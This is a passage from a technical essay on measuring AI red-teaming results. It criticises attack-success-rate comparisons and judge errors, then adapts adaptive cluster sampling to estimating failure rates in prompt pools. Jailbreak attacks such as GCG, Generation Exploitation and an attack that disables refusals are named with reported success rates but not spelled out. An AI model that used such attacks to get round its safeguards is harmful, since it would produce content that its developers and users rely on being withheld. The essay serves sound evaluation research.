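Another problem with the attack success rate is that testers define success differently. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and each reported rate measures its own quantity accurately.

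Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is an attack called Generation Exploitation, whose developers reported a success rate of 89% on one model, compared with 31% for an older attack, GCG. Generation Exploitation had 392 tries at each request, and its developers scored only the most promising reply, while GCG had a single reply. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, without any attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta. They sent each request 50 times, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published attacks had a reported rate of 88% on that model, under a somewhat different judge.

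Many of those 160 requests are not harmful. One is for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political category. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

A judge's errors can also make equally safe systems appear to have different failure rates. In one example, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from both. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable replies, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of acceptable replies, so the measured rate is 60%.

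These objections concern estimates of failure rates. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that aims only to show that a failure is possible, since one real example is enough.

Researchers often don't define attack success themselves. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), of which 66 report an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave none, 23 took one from earlier work, and 18 left it to the judging model, with some overlap.

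To see how much this matters, Wan and colleagues ran GCG against two Llama models and gave the same 1,040 replies to eight automated judges from the literature. A human annotator counted successes in 4.2% of replies from Llama 2 and 5.0% from Llama 3. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of them disagreed about which model was weaker:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
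| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many fake news stories and reviews that the annotator had counted. OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The rate also depended on the cutoff. With one judge that scored replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when counting scores of 3 and above, and 1.3% when counting only 5s.

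The human figures come from one annotator, so they are a reference point rather than the truth. Larger differences appeared regardless of the judge. All eight judges rated a second attack, which disables a model's refusals, 58 to 91 percentage points above GCG.

In a loop, the judge also influences which prompts come next. In one check on CART, six other models reviewed 282 verdicts from a single run and agreed with 98.9% of them. If judges agree that closely on the same replies, much of the spread from 27.7% to 77.0% probably arose because their feedback led the loop to different prompts. This is hard to confirm because Zhang and colleagues ran each combination only once.

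A mistaken verdict can therefore do more damage in a loop than in a random sample. In a random sample it adds one false failure, but a loop also archives the misjudged prompt and uses it as a parent, so if the judge makes the same mistake on similar prompts, the loop will collect more of them. OpenAI found such a cluster in its challenging prompts. GPT-5.5 scored worse than GPT-5.4 on hate, and OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. A loop with that grader could have used much of its budget on translation requests and produced a high success rate for a model that was following the policies.

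## Adaptive cluster sampling and its unbiased estimators

Nobody can work out the chance that a red-teaming loop would have tested a given prompt. Adaptive cluster sampling also tests near the failures it finds, but its rules are simple enough for the surveyor to calculate these probabilities, which the estimate needs. Thompson circulated the design as a preprint in 1989 and published it in 1990. Statisticians had already studied surveys in which earlier results determine what is sampled next, but Solomon and Zacks (1970) thought the theoretically best design was too complex to carry out and called for simpler ones.

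### The design

The population has N units, and unit i has a value yᵢ. The value could be a count of birds, a severity score for a model's reply, or just 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Before sampling, the surveyor defines a neighbourhood for every unit and chooses a condition, usually that y reaches some threshold. The survey then goes as follows:

1. Draw a simple random sample of n₁ units and observe their values.
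2. Whenever a unit meets the condition, observe every unit in its neighbourhood.
3. Do the same for any newly observed unit that meets the condition, and stop when no new unit does.

Thompson illustrates this with a map of 400 squares on which objects lie in a few clumps. A square's neighbours are the four squares that share a side with it, and a square meets the condition if it contains at least one object. An initial random sample of 10 squares grows to 45.

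Neighbourhoods must not depend on the y-values, so the surveyor can't redraw them after seeing where the failures are. They must also be symmetric, meaning that if B is a neighbour of A, then A is a neighbour of B. Without symmetry, a search from A might reach B while a search from B never reaches A, and the two units would have different chances of entering the sample. Defining a prompt's neighbours as the ten nearest by embedding breaks this rule, because A can be among B's ten nearest without B being among A's. Defining them as all prompts within a fixed distance satisfies it. Neighbourhoods made of rewrites that a language model generates during the test satisfy neither requirement.

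The smallest example in the preprint has five units in a row, with values 1, 0, 2, 10 and 1000. Each unit's neighbours are the units next to it, and the condition is y ≥ 5. Suppose the initial sample contains the units with values 1 and 1000. The unit with value 1 does not meet the condition, so the surveyor does not observe its neighbour. The unit with value 1000 does, so the surveyor observes its neighbour, 10. That also meets the condition, so the surveyor observes 2, which does not meet it, and the search stops.

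The units 2, 10 and 1000 form a cluster, which is everything the surveyor observes by drawing 1000. Within it, 10 and 1000 form a network, because drawing either one brings in the other. Unit 2 is an edge unit. It enters the sample when the surveyor draws 10 or 1000, but drawing 2 does not lead to either of them. Any unit that does not meet the condition counts as a network of one, so this population has four networks: {1}, {0}, {2} and {10, 1000}. Clusters can overlap because they can share edge units, but every unit belongs to exactly one network.

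### Why edge units are a problem

Let m be the number of units in a unit's own network, and let a be the total number of units in any networks that it borders. The unit stays out of the final sample only if the initial draws miss all m + a of these units. Its inclusion probability is therefore

1 − C(N − m − a, n₁)/C(N, n₁)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n units from N. For a unit that meets the condition, a is zero and the search reveals m, because it always observes the whole network.

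The value of a may be unknown for an edge unit. With two initial draws from the five-unit population, the unit with value 2 has m = 1 and a = 2, so its inclusion probability is 0.9. But a surveyor who draws 0 and 2 stops without seeing 10 or 1000. The surveyor would have the same data if the neighbour of 2 had been below the threshold, which would make the probability 0.4, or if that neighbour had met the condition and the last unit had not, which would make it 0.7.

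The error can be large. In the prompt pool, with 1,000 initial draws, a harmless prompt on the border of one group has about the same inclusion probability as the group's failures, 0.4. If it is drawn initially and none of those failures is, it looks the same to the tester as a harmless prompt far from any group, whose probability is 0.01. The tester could tell them apart by testing all the neighbours of every prompt that passed, but the design is used to avoid those tests.

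Surveys that find patients through a sample of hospitals have a similar problem, but it is easier to solve. Patone and Zhang (2020), in *Incidence weighting estimation under bipartite incidence graph sampling*, trace the theory back to Birnbaum and Sirken, who studied such surveys in 1965. A patient treated by three hospitals can enter the sample through any of them, so the surveyor has to learn about all three, including any outside the sample. The surveyor can usually do this by asking, but an edge unit drawn on its own doesn't show how else it could have entered the sample.

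### Three unbiased estimators

Thompson's solution is to count a unit that doesn't meet the condition only if it was in the initial random sample, and to leave it out of the estimate if the search reached it only from a neighbouring network. The probability that the initial sample includes the unit is n₁/N, regardless of its neighbours. Under this rule, three estimators of the population mean μ are unbiased.

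The simplest estimator is the mean of the n₁ initial values. It is unbiased because it is the ordinary Horvitz-Thompson estimator with every inclusion probability equal to n₁/N, but it ignores everything the surveyor found by following up.

The modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimator replaces the value of each initial draw with the mean of the network it belongs to. If wₖ is that network mean for the k-th draw, the estimator is

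t_HH = (1/n₁) Σ wₖ

with the sum running over the initial draws. A network that contains two of the initial draws counts twice. To see that the estimator is unbiased, take a network of m units with total value Y. On average n₁m/N of the initial draws fall in it, and each adds Y/m divided by n₁. The network therefore contributes Y/N on average, and adding up all the networks gives μ.

Meeden and Qureshi (2024) describe a more intuitive version of this proof in *Adaptive cluster sampling, a quasi Bayesian approach*. It uses a second population in which each unit's value is the mean of its network. Both populations have the same total, because averaging within a network only spreads its total evenly. The modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimator is an ordinary sample mean from this second population, so it is unbiased for the same reason as any other sample mean.

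The modified Horvitz-Thompson estimator counts each network once, however many initial draws fall in it, and divides its total by the chance of finding it. Of the C(N, n₁) equally likely initial samples, C(N − m, n₁) miss a network of m units altogether. The chance that the initial sample contains at least one of its units is therefore

π = 1 − C(N − m, n₁)/C(N, n₁)

For a network of one this reduces to n₁/N. For a group of 50 failing prompts with 1,000 initial draws it is about 0.395, as before. Let Yⱼ be the total of network j, and let Vⱼ be 1 if the initial sample hits that network and 0 otherwise. Then

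t_HT = (1/N) Σ VⱼYⱼ/πⱼ

As with the ordinary estimator, the probabilities cancel on average and leave (1/N) Σ Yⱼ, which equals μ because every unit belongs to exactly one network. The help page *Adaptive Cluster Sampling for Estimating a Mean*, from the US government laboratory PNNL, describes environmental survey-planning software that uses this estimator.

Edge units take effort to survey even when their values are left out of the estimate. Brown, Salehi and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive and unequal probability survey designs for environmental management*, describe a duck survey that began with 10 plots, only one of which triggered a search. The estimate used 16 plots, but the observers had to check many more to find where the ducks stopped. Brown and colleagues add that fieldwork is hard to plan because the final sample size isn't known in advance.

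A fixed budget makes this worse, because both modified estimators require the size of each sampled network, and the surveyor won't know that size if the budget runs out partway through. Zhang and Oğuz-Alper (2020), in *Bipartite incidence graph sampling*, study searches that stop after a set number of rounds. They find that the surveyor generally has to either sample further, to identify every unit that could have led to an observed one, or drop some observations from the estimate. A red team using this design would do better to start with fewer prompts and reserve enough tests to finish the networks it finds.

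### The five-unit population in full

The five-unit population has a true mean of 1013/5 = 202.6. With two initial draws, there are ten possible initial samples, all equally likely. A network of one unit has π = 1 − 6/10 = 0.4, and the network {10, 1000} has π = 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

For the initial sample of 1 and 1000, the sample mean is 500.5. The network means are 1 and 505, so the modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimate is (1 + 505)/2 = 253. The modified Horvitz-Thompson estimate is (1/0.4 + 1010/0.7)/5 = 289.07. The unit with value 2 is also in the final sample, but neither modified estimator uses it.

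Thompson compares these with two naive estimators. One is the mean of all observed units, here 1013/4 = 253.25. The other is the average of the cluster means, with edge units included in their clusters, here (1 + 1012/3)/2 = 169.17.

| Drawn | Added | Initial mean | Modified Hansen-Hurwitz | Modified Horvitz-Thompson | Mean of all observed units | Mean of cluster means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
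| 1, 0 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 2 | none | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0, 2 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 10 | 1000, 2 | 5.50 | 253.00 | 289.07 | 253.25 | 169.17 |
| 1, 1000 | 10, 2 | 500.50 | 253.00 | 289.07 | 253.25 | 169.17 |
| 0, 10 | 1000, 2 | 5.00 | 252.50 | 288.57 | 253.00 | 168.67 |
| 0, 1000 | 10, 2 | 500.00 | 252.50 | 288.57 | 253.00 | 168.67 |
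| 2, 10 | 1000 | 6.00 | 253.50 | 289.57 | 337.33 | 337.33 |
| 2, 1000 | 10 | 501.00 | 253.50 | 289.57 | 337.33 | 337.33 |
| 10, 1000 | 2 | 505.00 | 505.00 | 288.57 | 337.33 | 337.33 |
| Average | | 202.6 | 202.6 | 202.6 | 202.75 | 169.07 |
| Bias | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | −33.53 |
| Mean squared error | | 59,615 | 22,862 | 17,418 | 18,660 | 18,093 |

(The preprint gives the last bias as −33.43 and the last error as 18,086, because of an arithmetic slip in the two rows that should read 169.17.)

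The mean of all observed units has a bias of only 0.15 by coincidence. The units with values 10 and 1000 appear in seven of the ten final samples, of which four contain four units and three contain three. Their average weight in the mean is therefore (4 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/3)/10 = 0.2, exactly the weight of one unit in five. Only the small values get the wrong weights. In the pool of prompts, the same kind of average was about 34 times too high. The mean of cluster means is too low here mostly because it includes the edge unit with 10 and 1000, which lowers the cluster's mean from 505 to 337.

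The final sample has 3.1 units on average. For the mean of a simple random sample of that size, the variance formula gives 24,359. The initial mean has a much higher variance because it uses only two observations. Compared with the random sample, the modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimator has 6% lower variance and the modified Horvitz-Thompson estimator 28% lower. Both naive means are biased, but they also have lower mean squared error than the random sample because their estimates vary less.

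The modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimator improves on the initial mean by removing the variation within networks. It makes no difference whether the surveyor draws 10 or 1000, because the estimator replaces both with their network's mean, 505. When the values are only 0 and 1, networks have no internal variation to remove, so this estimator equals the initial mean. It does worst on the last sample in the table, where both draws fall in the same network and the estimate is 505. The modified Horvitz-Thompson estimator counts that network once and gives 288.57.

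Counting edge units only when they are in the initial sample is one of several options. Zhang and Oğuz-Alper also try the reverse, counting unit 2 only when the search reaches it from 10 or 1000. This estimator is also unbiased, with a slightly larger variance of 17,534. The reverse rule does not work in general, because an edge unit may border two networks, only one of which the search has found.

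### Averaging over the initial samples

The last three samples in the table all end with the same data, 2, 10 and 1000. Yet the modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimate is 253.50 for two of them and 505 for the other, depending only on which units the surveyor drew first. Once the surveyor has the values of all three units, the order adds no information about the population.

The Rao-Blackwell theorem gives a way to remove this kind of noise. It starts from an unbiased estimator and a sufficient statistic, which is a summary of the data that keeps all the information about the unknown values. Here that statistic, D, is the set of distinct units observed, with their labels and values. The improved estimator is the original estimator's average over all the initial samples that would have led to the same D. These samples get equal weight because the initial draw is a simple random sample, which makes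 them equally likely.

An initial sample would have led to the same data if it had consisted of n₁ of the observed units, with at least one from every observed network. It need not include edge units that border an observed network. For the data 2, 10 and 1000, all three pairs qualify. For 1, 2, 10 and 1000, only {1, 10} and {1, 1000} do. For example, {1, 2} would not have led to 10, and {10, 1000} would not have led to 1.

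The improved estimator is still unbiased, because averaging within each possible D does not change the overall average. Its variance can only fall or stay the same, since

var(t) = var(E[t | D]) + E[var(t | D)]

and the improvement removes the second term, which is never negative. The ten initial samples produce six different sets of data:

| Final data | Initial samples leading to it | Improved Hansen-Hurwitz | Improved Horvitz-Thompson |
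|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0, 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2, 10, 1000 | 2 | 253.00 | 289.07 |
| 0, 2, 10, 1000 | 2 | 252.50 | 288.57 |
| 2, 10, 1000 | 3 | 337.33 | 289.24 |
| Average over the ten samples | | 202.6 | 202.6 |
| Variance | | 18,645 | 17,418.3 |

The variance of the Hansen-Hurwitz version falls from 22,862 to 18,645, while that of the Horvitz-Thompson version barely changes, from 17,418.4 to 17,418.3. Starting from the initial mean gives the same final estimator as starting from the modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimator. For the data 2, 10 and 1000, the three initial means are 6, 501 and 505, which average 337.33. Thompson proves that the two starting points always give the same result, because the modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimator is an average of initial means over all samples with the same number of draws in each network.

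The method gives two different answers, 337.33 and 289.24, for the same data because D is not complete. If D were complete, the only function of D that averages to zero for every possible population would be zero itself, and the answer would be unique. The difference between the two improved estimators is a counterexample. It is −36.07 for four of the ten samples, 48.10 for three and zero for the rest, so it averages to zero. It also averages to zero for any other set of values, since both estimators are always unbiased. Thompson attributes the incompleteness to the unit labels in the data. The theorem can therefore improve an estimator without identifying a single best one.

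Listing all the possible initial samples quickly becomes impractical, because there are C(ν, n₁) candidates to check when the final sample has ν units. *Adaptive Sampling for Multi-Robot Wide Area Prospecting* (Low, Gordon and colleagues, 2005) uses formulas that count the qualifying samples instead. Each count takes 2ᵏ terms, where k is the number of networks in the sample with more than one unit. A tester who finds all four groups in the prompt pool needs 16 terms per count, but 20 networks would require about a million. *Improved unbiased estimators in adaptive cluster sampling* (Dryver and Thompson, 2005) offers a compromise that averages over fewer of the possible samples. The resulting estimators improve on the usual ones and are as easy to compute.

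Low and colleagues also show that the improvement in the Horvitz-Thompson version depends only on the values of the edge units and disappears if those are all zero. The Hansen-Hurwitz version also gains by averaging over how many initial draws fell in each network.

Their application was a simulated team of robots looking for zirconium on the Moon. The map had 560 squares with a true mean concentration of 0.648% by weight. In one run, 80 initial squares grew to 150, and the plain mean of those 150 was 1.070. The unbiased estimators came much closer:

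| Estimator | Estimate | Estimated standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Horvitz-Thompson | 0.665 | 0.043 |
| Improved Horvitz-Thompson | 0.656 | 0.040 |
| Modified Hansen-Hurwitz | 0.624 | 0.053 |
| Improved Hansen-Hurwitz | 0.648 | 0.027 |

Here the improved Hansen-Hurwitz estimator has the smallest estimated error, whereas the Horvitz-Thompson versions were more precise in the five-unit population. Over 20 runs with samples of about this size, the plain mean had a root-mean-square error of 0.406, compared with about 0.05 or less for the unbiased estimators.

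### Estimating the error

A surveyor with one sample also needs an estimate of its variance. The modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimator is a sample mean of network means, so the usual formula applies:

v_HH = (N − n₁)/(N n₁(n₁ − 1)) × Σ (wₖ − t_HH)²

For the modified Horvitz-Thompson estimator, the surveyor also needs πⱼₖ, the chance that the initial sample hits both network j and network k. This is

πⱼₖ = 1 − [C(N − mⱼ, n₁) + C(N − mₖ, n₁) − C(N − mⱼ − mₖ, n₁)]/C(N, n₁)

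and πⱼⱼ is just πⱼ. The variance estimate sums over all pairs of networks that the initial sample hit, including each network paired with itself:

v_HT = (1/N²) ΣΣ (YⱼYₖ/πⱼₖ) × (πⱼₖ/(πⱼπₖ) − 1)

Both estimators are unbiased. To estimate the variance of an improved estimator, the surveyor averages the variance estimate over the qualifying initial samples and subtracts the variance of the original estimates across those samples. This estimate is also unbiased, but for some data it is negative, which makes it useless as a variance.

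Even the ordinary variance estimates can be badly misleading when the initial sample misses the important network. In the five-unit population, the sample {1, 0} gives an estimated mean of 0.50 and, with either formula, an estimated variance of 0.15 for that mean. The standard error is about 0.4, but the estimate is 202 too low. Three of the ten possible samples miss the network. The sample {10, 1000} finds it, but the Hansen-Hurwitz variance estimate is zero because both draws have the same network mean, even though the estimate of 505 is more than twice the true mean.

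Meeden and Qureshi make a related objection to unbiasedness. If the initial sample finds none of a rare species, the estimated total is zero, which is too low. To be right on average, the estimator has to be too high when the sample finds a lot. In the prompt pool, a tester who finds all four groups has seen all 200 failures, but the modified Horvitz-Thompson estimate is 4 × 50/0.395, or about 506. The tester can't know that there are no more groups, but might reasonably suspect that 506 is too high if they think failures are rare.

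Their alternative incorporates that suspicion. It first estimates how many units have non-zero values, using a prior distribution that favours small numbers, and then fills in the unseen values using the observed ones. In their simulations this gave better estimates than the standard method, but the gain depends on non-zero units being rare. They also left out samples with very few non-zero units, because they thought no method could estimate sensibly from them without further information. A tester working on a fairly reliable model would often get such samples.

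## What adaptive cluster sampling gains for a yes-or-no failure

In the examples where adaptive cluster sampling did well, values varied a lot within a network, as with 10 and 1000 in the five-unit population. If y is just 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, every value already equals its network's mean, so the modified Hansen-Hurwitz estimator is the initial mean:

t_HH = (1/n₁) Σ wₖ = (1/n₁) Σ yₖ

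This is the share of the initial sample that failed, so a tester who follows up every failure gets the same estimate as one who stops after the initial sample.

### When the Horvitz-Thompson version helps

The modified Horvitz-Thompson estimator uses the follow-up tests to find the size m of each failing network. A network that the initial sample hits adds m/(Nπ) to the estimated prevalence, where π is the chance of hitting it. Let λ = n₁m/N, the average number of initial draws that land in the network. When λ is small, π is almost equal to λ, so m cancels and the network adds about 1/n₁, the same amount that one failure adds to the mean of the initial sample. The estimate then differs from the initial mean only when a network is hit more than once, because the mean counts every hit and the estimator counts the network once.

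For rare failures in networks of equal size, the gain has a simple formula. The number of hits on a network roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. When estimating the total number of failures, the initial mean adds m/λ for each hit, which has variance m²/λ. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator adds m/π if there is at least one hit, which has variance m²(1 − π)/π. Since π ≈ 1 − e^(−λ), the second variance divided by the first is about

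λ/(e^λ − 1)

This ratio is 0.95 when λ is 0.1, 0.77 when λ is 0.5 and 0.31 when λ is 2. The gain therefore comes almost entirely from networks large enough to be hit repeatedly, and it has to be big enough to justify the follow-up tests.

### Thompson's three maps

Thompson calculated exact variances for three maps of 400 squares. The first has 190 objects in 21 squares, which form networks of 4, 6 and 11 squares. The second is the same map with each square marked only as empty or occupied. The third has 189 objects in nine squares, with 168 of them in just two. The table gives the variance of each adaptive estimate divided by that of a simple random sample of the same average size, so a figure below 1 means the adaptive estimate has the lower variance.

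| Initial squares | Presence or absence, Hansen-Hurwitz | Presence or absence, Horvitz-Thompson | Counts on the same map, Horvitz-Thompson | Counts on the rarest map, Horvitz-Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 0.357 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 1.72 | 0.89 | 0.341 |
| 50 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.273 |
| 100 | 1.46 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.195 |
| 200 | 1.27 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.072 |

For presence or absence, the Hansen-Hurwitz version is always worse than random sampling. Its ratio falls from 1.93 to 1.27 as the sample grows, but only because follow-up squares make up a smaller share of the sample. The Horvitz-Thompson version matches random sampling at about 50 initial squares, an eighth of the map. At that size, an average of 1.4 initial squares land in the largest network.

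For counts on the rarest map, adaptive sampling gives a large gain even with one initial square. A surveyor who draws the square with one object also finds the neighbouring square with 82 objects, so it hardly matters which of the two is drawn first. This gain doesn't depend on repeated hits, and the Hansen-Hurwitz version gets most of it, with ratios from 0.357 to 0.319.

In *Adaptive two-stage inverse sampling design to estimate density, abundance, and occupancy*, Salehi and Smith (2021) reach the same conclusion about yes-or-no data. They simulated a map of 300 squares with two large occupied patches, divided it into 12 blocks, and ran adaptive cluster sampling within the blocks. Compared with an ordinary sample of the same size from each block, its efficiency was 0.77 to 0.84 with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and 0.51 to 0.71 with Hansen-Hurwitz, where 1 means equal precision. It was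 less precise at every sample size, even when the samples covered 134 of the 300 squares. One reason is that they counted only squares sharing a side as neighbours, which split the two patches into many small networks.

### The same calculation for prompts

In the pool of 100,000 prompts, with 1,000 initial draws, λ is 0.5 for each group of 50 failures and π is 0.395. The variance of the estimated number of failures is about

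4 × 50² × 0.605/0.395 ≈ 15,300

The square root is 124 failures, or 0.124 percentage points of the pool. (The exact variance includes a small correction for pairs of groups, which doesn't change the rounded figure.)

The second half of the table below repeats the calculation for ten million prompts with the same prevalence and group size, so there are 400 groups. The initial sample is still 1,000 prompts, which reduces λ to 0.005.

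| Pool | Method | Average tests | Standard error (percentage points) | Average failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Initial sample alone | 1,000 | 0.141 | 2 |
| 100,000 | Adaptive, Horvitz-Thompson | 1,171 | 0.124 | 79 |
| 100,000 | Simple random sample | 1,171 | 0.130 | 2.3 |
| 10 million | Initial sample alone | 1,000 | 0.141 | 2 |
| 10 million | Adaptive, Horvitz-Thompson | 1,217 | 0.141 | 100 |
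| 10 million | Simple random sample | 1,217 | 0.128 | 2.4 |

In the smaller pool, the adaptive design's variance is about 9% lower than that of a random sample with the same number of tests. Its 171 follow-up tests improve the estimate as much as 288 extra random tests would. In the larger pool, its variance is 21% higher than that of random sampling, and its 217 follow-up tests improve the estimate only as much as two or three extra random tests would. To match random sampling, the adaptive design would need about 680 initial prompts in the smaller pool and about 68,000 in the larger one.

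The Rao-Blackwell method, which averages over the possible initial samples, makes little difference here. It doesn't change the Horvitz-Thompson estimate, because the edge prompts all have the value 0. In the smaller pool, it reduces the standard error of the Hansen-Hurwitz estimate from 0.141 to about 0.13, which only matches random sampling.

### Where the design pays

The design is much better at estimating graded severity. Suppose that in each group five failures have a severity of 10 and the other 45 have a severity of 1, for a total of 380 across the pool. A random sample of 1,171 prompts estimates this total with a standard error of 113% of its true value, because a few severe failures account for most of it. The adaptive design has a standard error of 62% of the true value, so its variance is 70% lower. Even in the pool of ten million, where the sample hardly ever hits a network twice,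 the variance is 60% lower than with random sampling.

Adaptive cluster sampling also works well when the tester can test a sizeable share of a small pool. With 5,000 initial prompts from the pool of 100,000, each group has a 92% chance of being found. The method then uses 5,385 tests on average and has a standard error of 0.029 percentage points, compared with 0.059 for a random sample of the same size. This would suit a fixed benchmark or a stored set of customer requests better than the stream of everything users might send.

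Follow-up tests may also be cheaper than initial ones. Thompson suggests a total cost of n₁c₁ + n₂c₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of initial and follow-up units, and c₁ and c₂ are their costs per unit. In fieldwork, the next plot is usually a short walk away. In red teaming, an expert who has worked out why one reply is dangerous can probably judge close variants of it quickly. If c₂ is a tenth of c₁, adaptive sampling in the smaller pool should be compared with a random sample of 1,017. The random sample has a standard error of 0.139, against 0.124 for adaptive sampling. In the larger pool, random sampling would still be slightly better.

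The most common reason to use the design on AI systems will probably be to collect failures. A developer who wants to diagnose or repair a problem can do more with 79 examples than with two. The edge prompts also help show which changes matter, because they resemble the failures but pass. Noon, Ishwar and Vasudevan (2006) found a similar benefit in fieldwork. Their paper, *Efficiency of Adaptive Cluster and Random Sampling in Detecting Terrestrial Herpetofauna*, reports that adaptive sampling found more amphibians and reptiles, and more rare species, than random sampling did in an Indian rainforest. They warn, however, that it may not suit every rare, clustered population.

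The adaptive design finds more failures, but not more kinds of failure. In the smaller pool, it finds at least one failure from 1.58 of the four groups on average, compared with 1.78 for a random sample of 1,171. A team that wants to discover as many different problems as possible would do better to use the follow-up tests on new random prompts.

### When prompts break the rules

The calculations above assume a fixed list of prompts, symmetric neighbourhoods, complete networks and fixed outcomes. Automated red teaming usually breaks all four.

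For yes-or-no failures, the tester can easily avoid this problem by reporting the failure rate of the initial random sample and leaving the follow-up tests out of the estimate. A language model can then rewrite the failing prompts in any way, and the search can stop at any time, without biasing the estimate. In the smaller pool, this raises the standard error from 0.124 to 0.141. The variants below are mainly for testers who want the follow-up results to improve the estimate, for example because they are measuring severity.

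**Rewrites are not symmetric.** Most of a model's rewrites also won't be in the original pool. One remedy is to generate the rewrites first, freeze the enlarged pool and define neighbours by a fixed distance. The estimate then applies to the enlarged pool, and the tester has to weight the prompts in it to estimate the failure rate in the original pool.

Another remedy is to do without neighbours. *Two-stage sequential sampling* (2005) proposes an adaptive design with no neighbourhoods and no edge units, which its abstract blames for limiting the efficiency of adaptive cluster sampling. The inverse design that Salehi and Smith tested also avoids them. Adapted to prompts, it works like this:

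1. Split the pool into blocks, such as topics, and test k random prompts from each.
2. If all k pass, leave the block.
3. If any fail, keep drawing random prompts from that block until k have passed.

If this takes ν tests, the estimated failure rate in the block is (ν − k)/(ν − 1), or 0 if the first k all pass. With k = 3 and the third pass on the ninth test, the estimate is 6/8, or 75%. The formula excludes the last test, which the stopping rule guarantees is a pass, to keep the estimate unbiased. On the yes-or-no map, this estimator's efficiency was 1.11 to 2.46, compared with at most 0.84 for adaptive cluster sampling.

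The prompt pool shows what this design can and can't do. In the best case, the tester splits it into 1,000 blocks of 100 and each group of failures falls inside a single block. With k = 2, the three designs compare as follows at about 2,008 tests each:

| Design | Standard error (percentage points) | Average failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse sampling in blocks | 0.062 | 8 |
| Adaptive cluster sampling | 0.084 | 117 |
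| Simple random sample | 0.099 | 4 |

Most of the inverse design's advantage comes from spreading the tests evenly over the blocks. Two random tests per block with no follow-up would already give 0.070. The advantage shrinks if the blocks cut across the groups. The design also finds few failures, so it is better for estimating how common failures are than for finding ones to fix.

**Networks may be too large to finish.** Fixing boundaries in advance lets the tester limit a search without causing bias. *Adaptive rectangular sampling* (Panahbehagh, 2016) describes an earlier two-stage design that samples blocks, then units within them, and can stop each search at the edge of its block. Because the boundaries don't depend on where the search started, a search from any failure in the shortened network still finds all the others, and the tester can calculate π as before.

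Stratified designs can handle networks that cross boundaries. Thompson (1989), in *Stratified Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, starts with a separate random sample from each stratum, such as a risk category, and gives five unbiased estimators. One uses only the part of a network that lies in the stratum where the search began. Another uses the whole network. If it has xₕ units in stratum h, which has Nₕ units and nₕ initial draws, the chance of hitting it is

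π = 1 − Π C(Nₕ − xₕ, nₕ)/C(Nₕ, nₕ)

with the product running over the strata. A tester can therefore sample suspect categories more heavily without biasing the estimate.

Stopping a fixed number of steps from the starting prompt is more of a problem, because the tester may not see everything that could have led to an observed prompt. Panahbehagh reports that such designs had biased estimators. *Estimator bias and efficiency for adaptive cluster sampling with order statistics* (Su and Quinn, 2003) uses simulated fish populations and real waterfowl data to examine the bias and efficiency of estimators when a stopping rule limits the search.

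Panahbehagh's rectangular design tests everything within a set radius of each initial failure and then stops. A unit's inclusion probability depends on how many units within that radius meet the condition, and the survey may not have observed all of them. In one example, a block has 28 cells and two initial draws. One cell has five cells within range that are known to meet the condition and three that were not observed. Its inclusion probability is 0.33 if none of the three meets the condition and 0.50 if all do. Panahbehagh assumes that half do, the same share as in the initial sample, which gives about 0.42. Such guesses cause some bias, but it was negligible in the simulations when samples were large enough. Checking the three unobserved cells would remove the bias.

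Design-based theory treats each prompt's result, y, as fixed, but a language model's outputs vary between runs. The tester should therefore run every prompt the same number of times, regardless of how the search reached it, and keep the first set of results. With one run per prompt, the estimator is then unbiased for the average probability of failure. Retrying only the prompts near known failures would bias it upwards.

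With all of these variants, a network can still break into pieces when prompts fail only some of the time. Ecologists have the same problem with animals that observers overlook. Salehi and Smith assume a detection rate above 80% and note that low detection rates can reduce the gains from adaptive designs. Running each prompt ten times and using the share of failures as y would make the networks more stable and give graded values, but it would take ten times as much compute.

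**The total number of tests is unknown in advance.** It can vary by more than 40% in the smaller pool, and real networks could vary in size much more. One way to limit it is to draw the initial prompts one at a time and stop once the total reaches a cap. The ordinary estimators are then biased, because finding a large network early leaves room for fewer initial draws. Statisticians have derived an unbiased estimator for this design.

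*Adaptive cluster sampling with clusters selected without replacement and stopping rule* (Gattone, Mohamed and Di Battista, 2016) combines a stopping rule with a design that never selects the same cluster twice. *Inverse Adaptive Cluster Sampling with Unequal Selection Probabilities* (Salehi, Moradi and colleagues, 2015) combines adaptive cluster sampling with inverse sampling, which aims for a set number of rare units, and gives an unbiased estimator. This second design would suit a team that needs, say, 100 failures for a repair and can let the number of tests vary.

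### Estimates that assume a model

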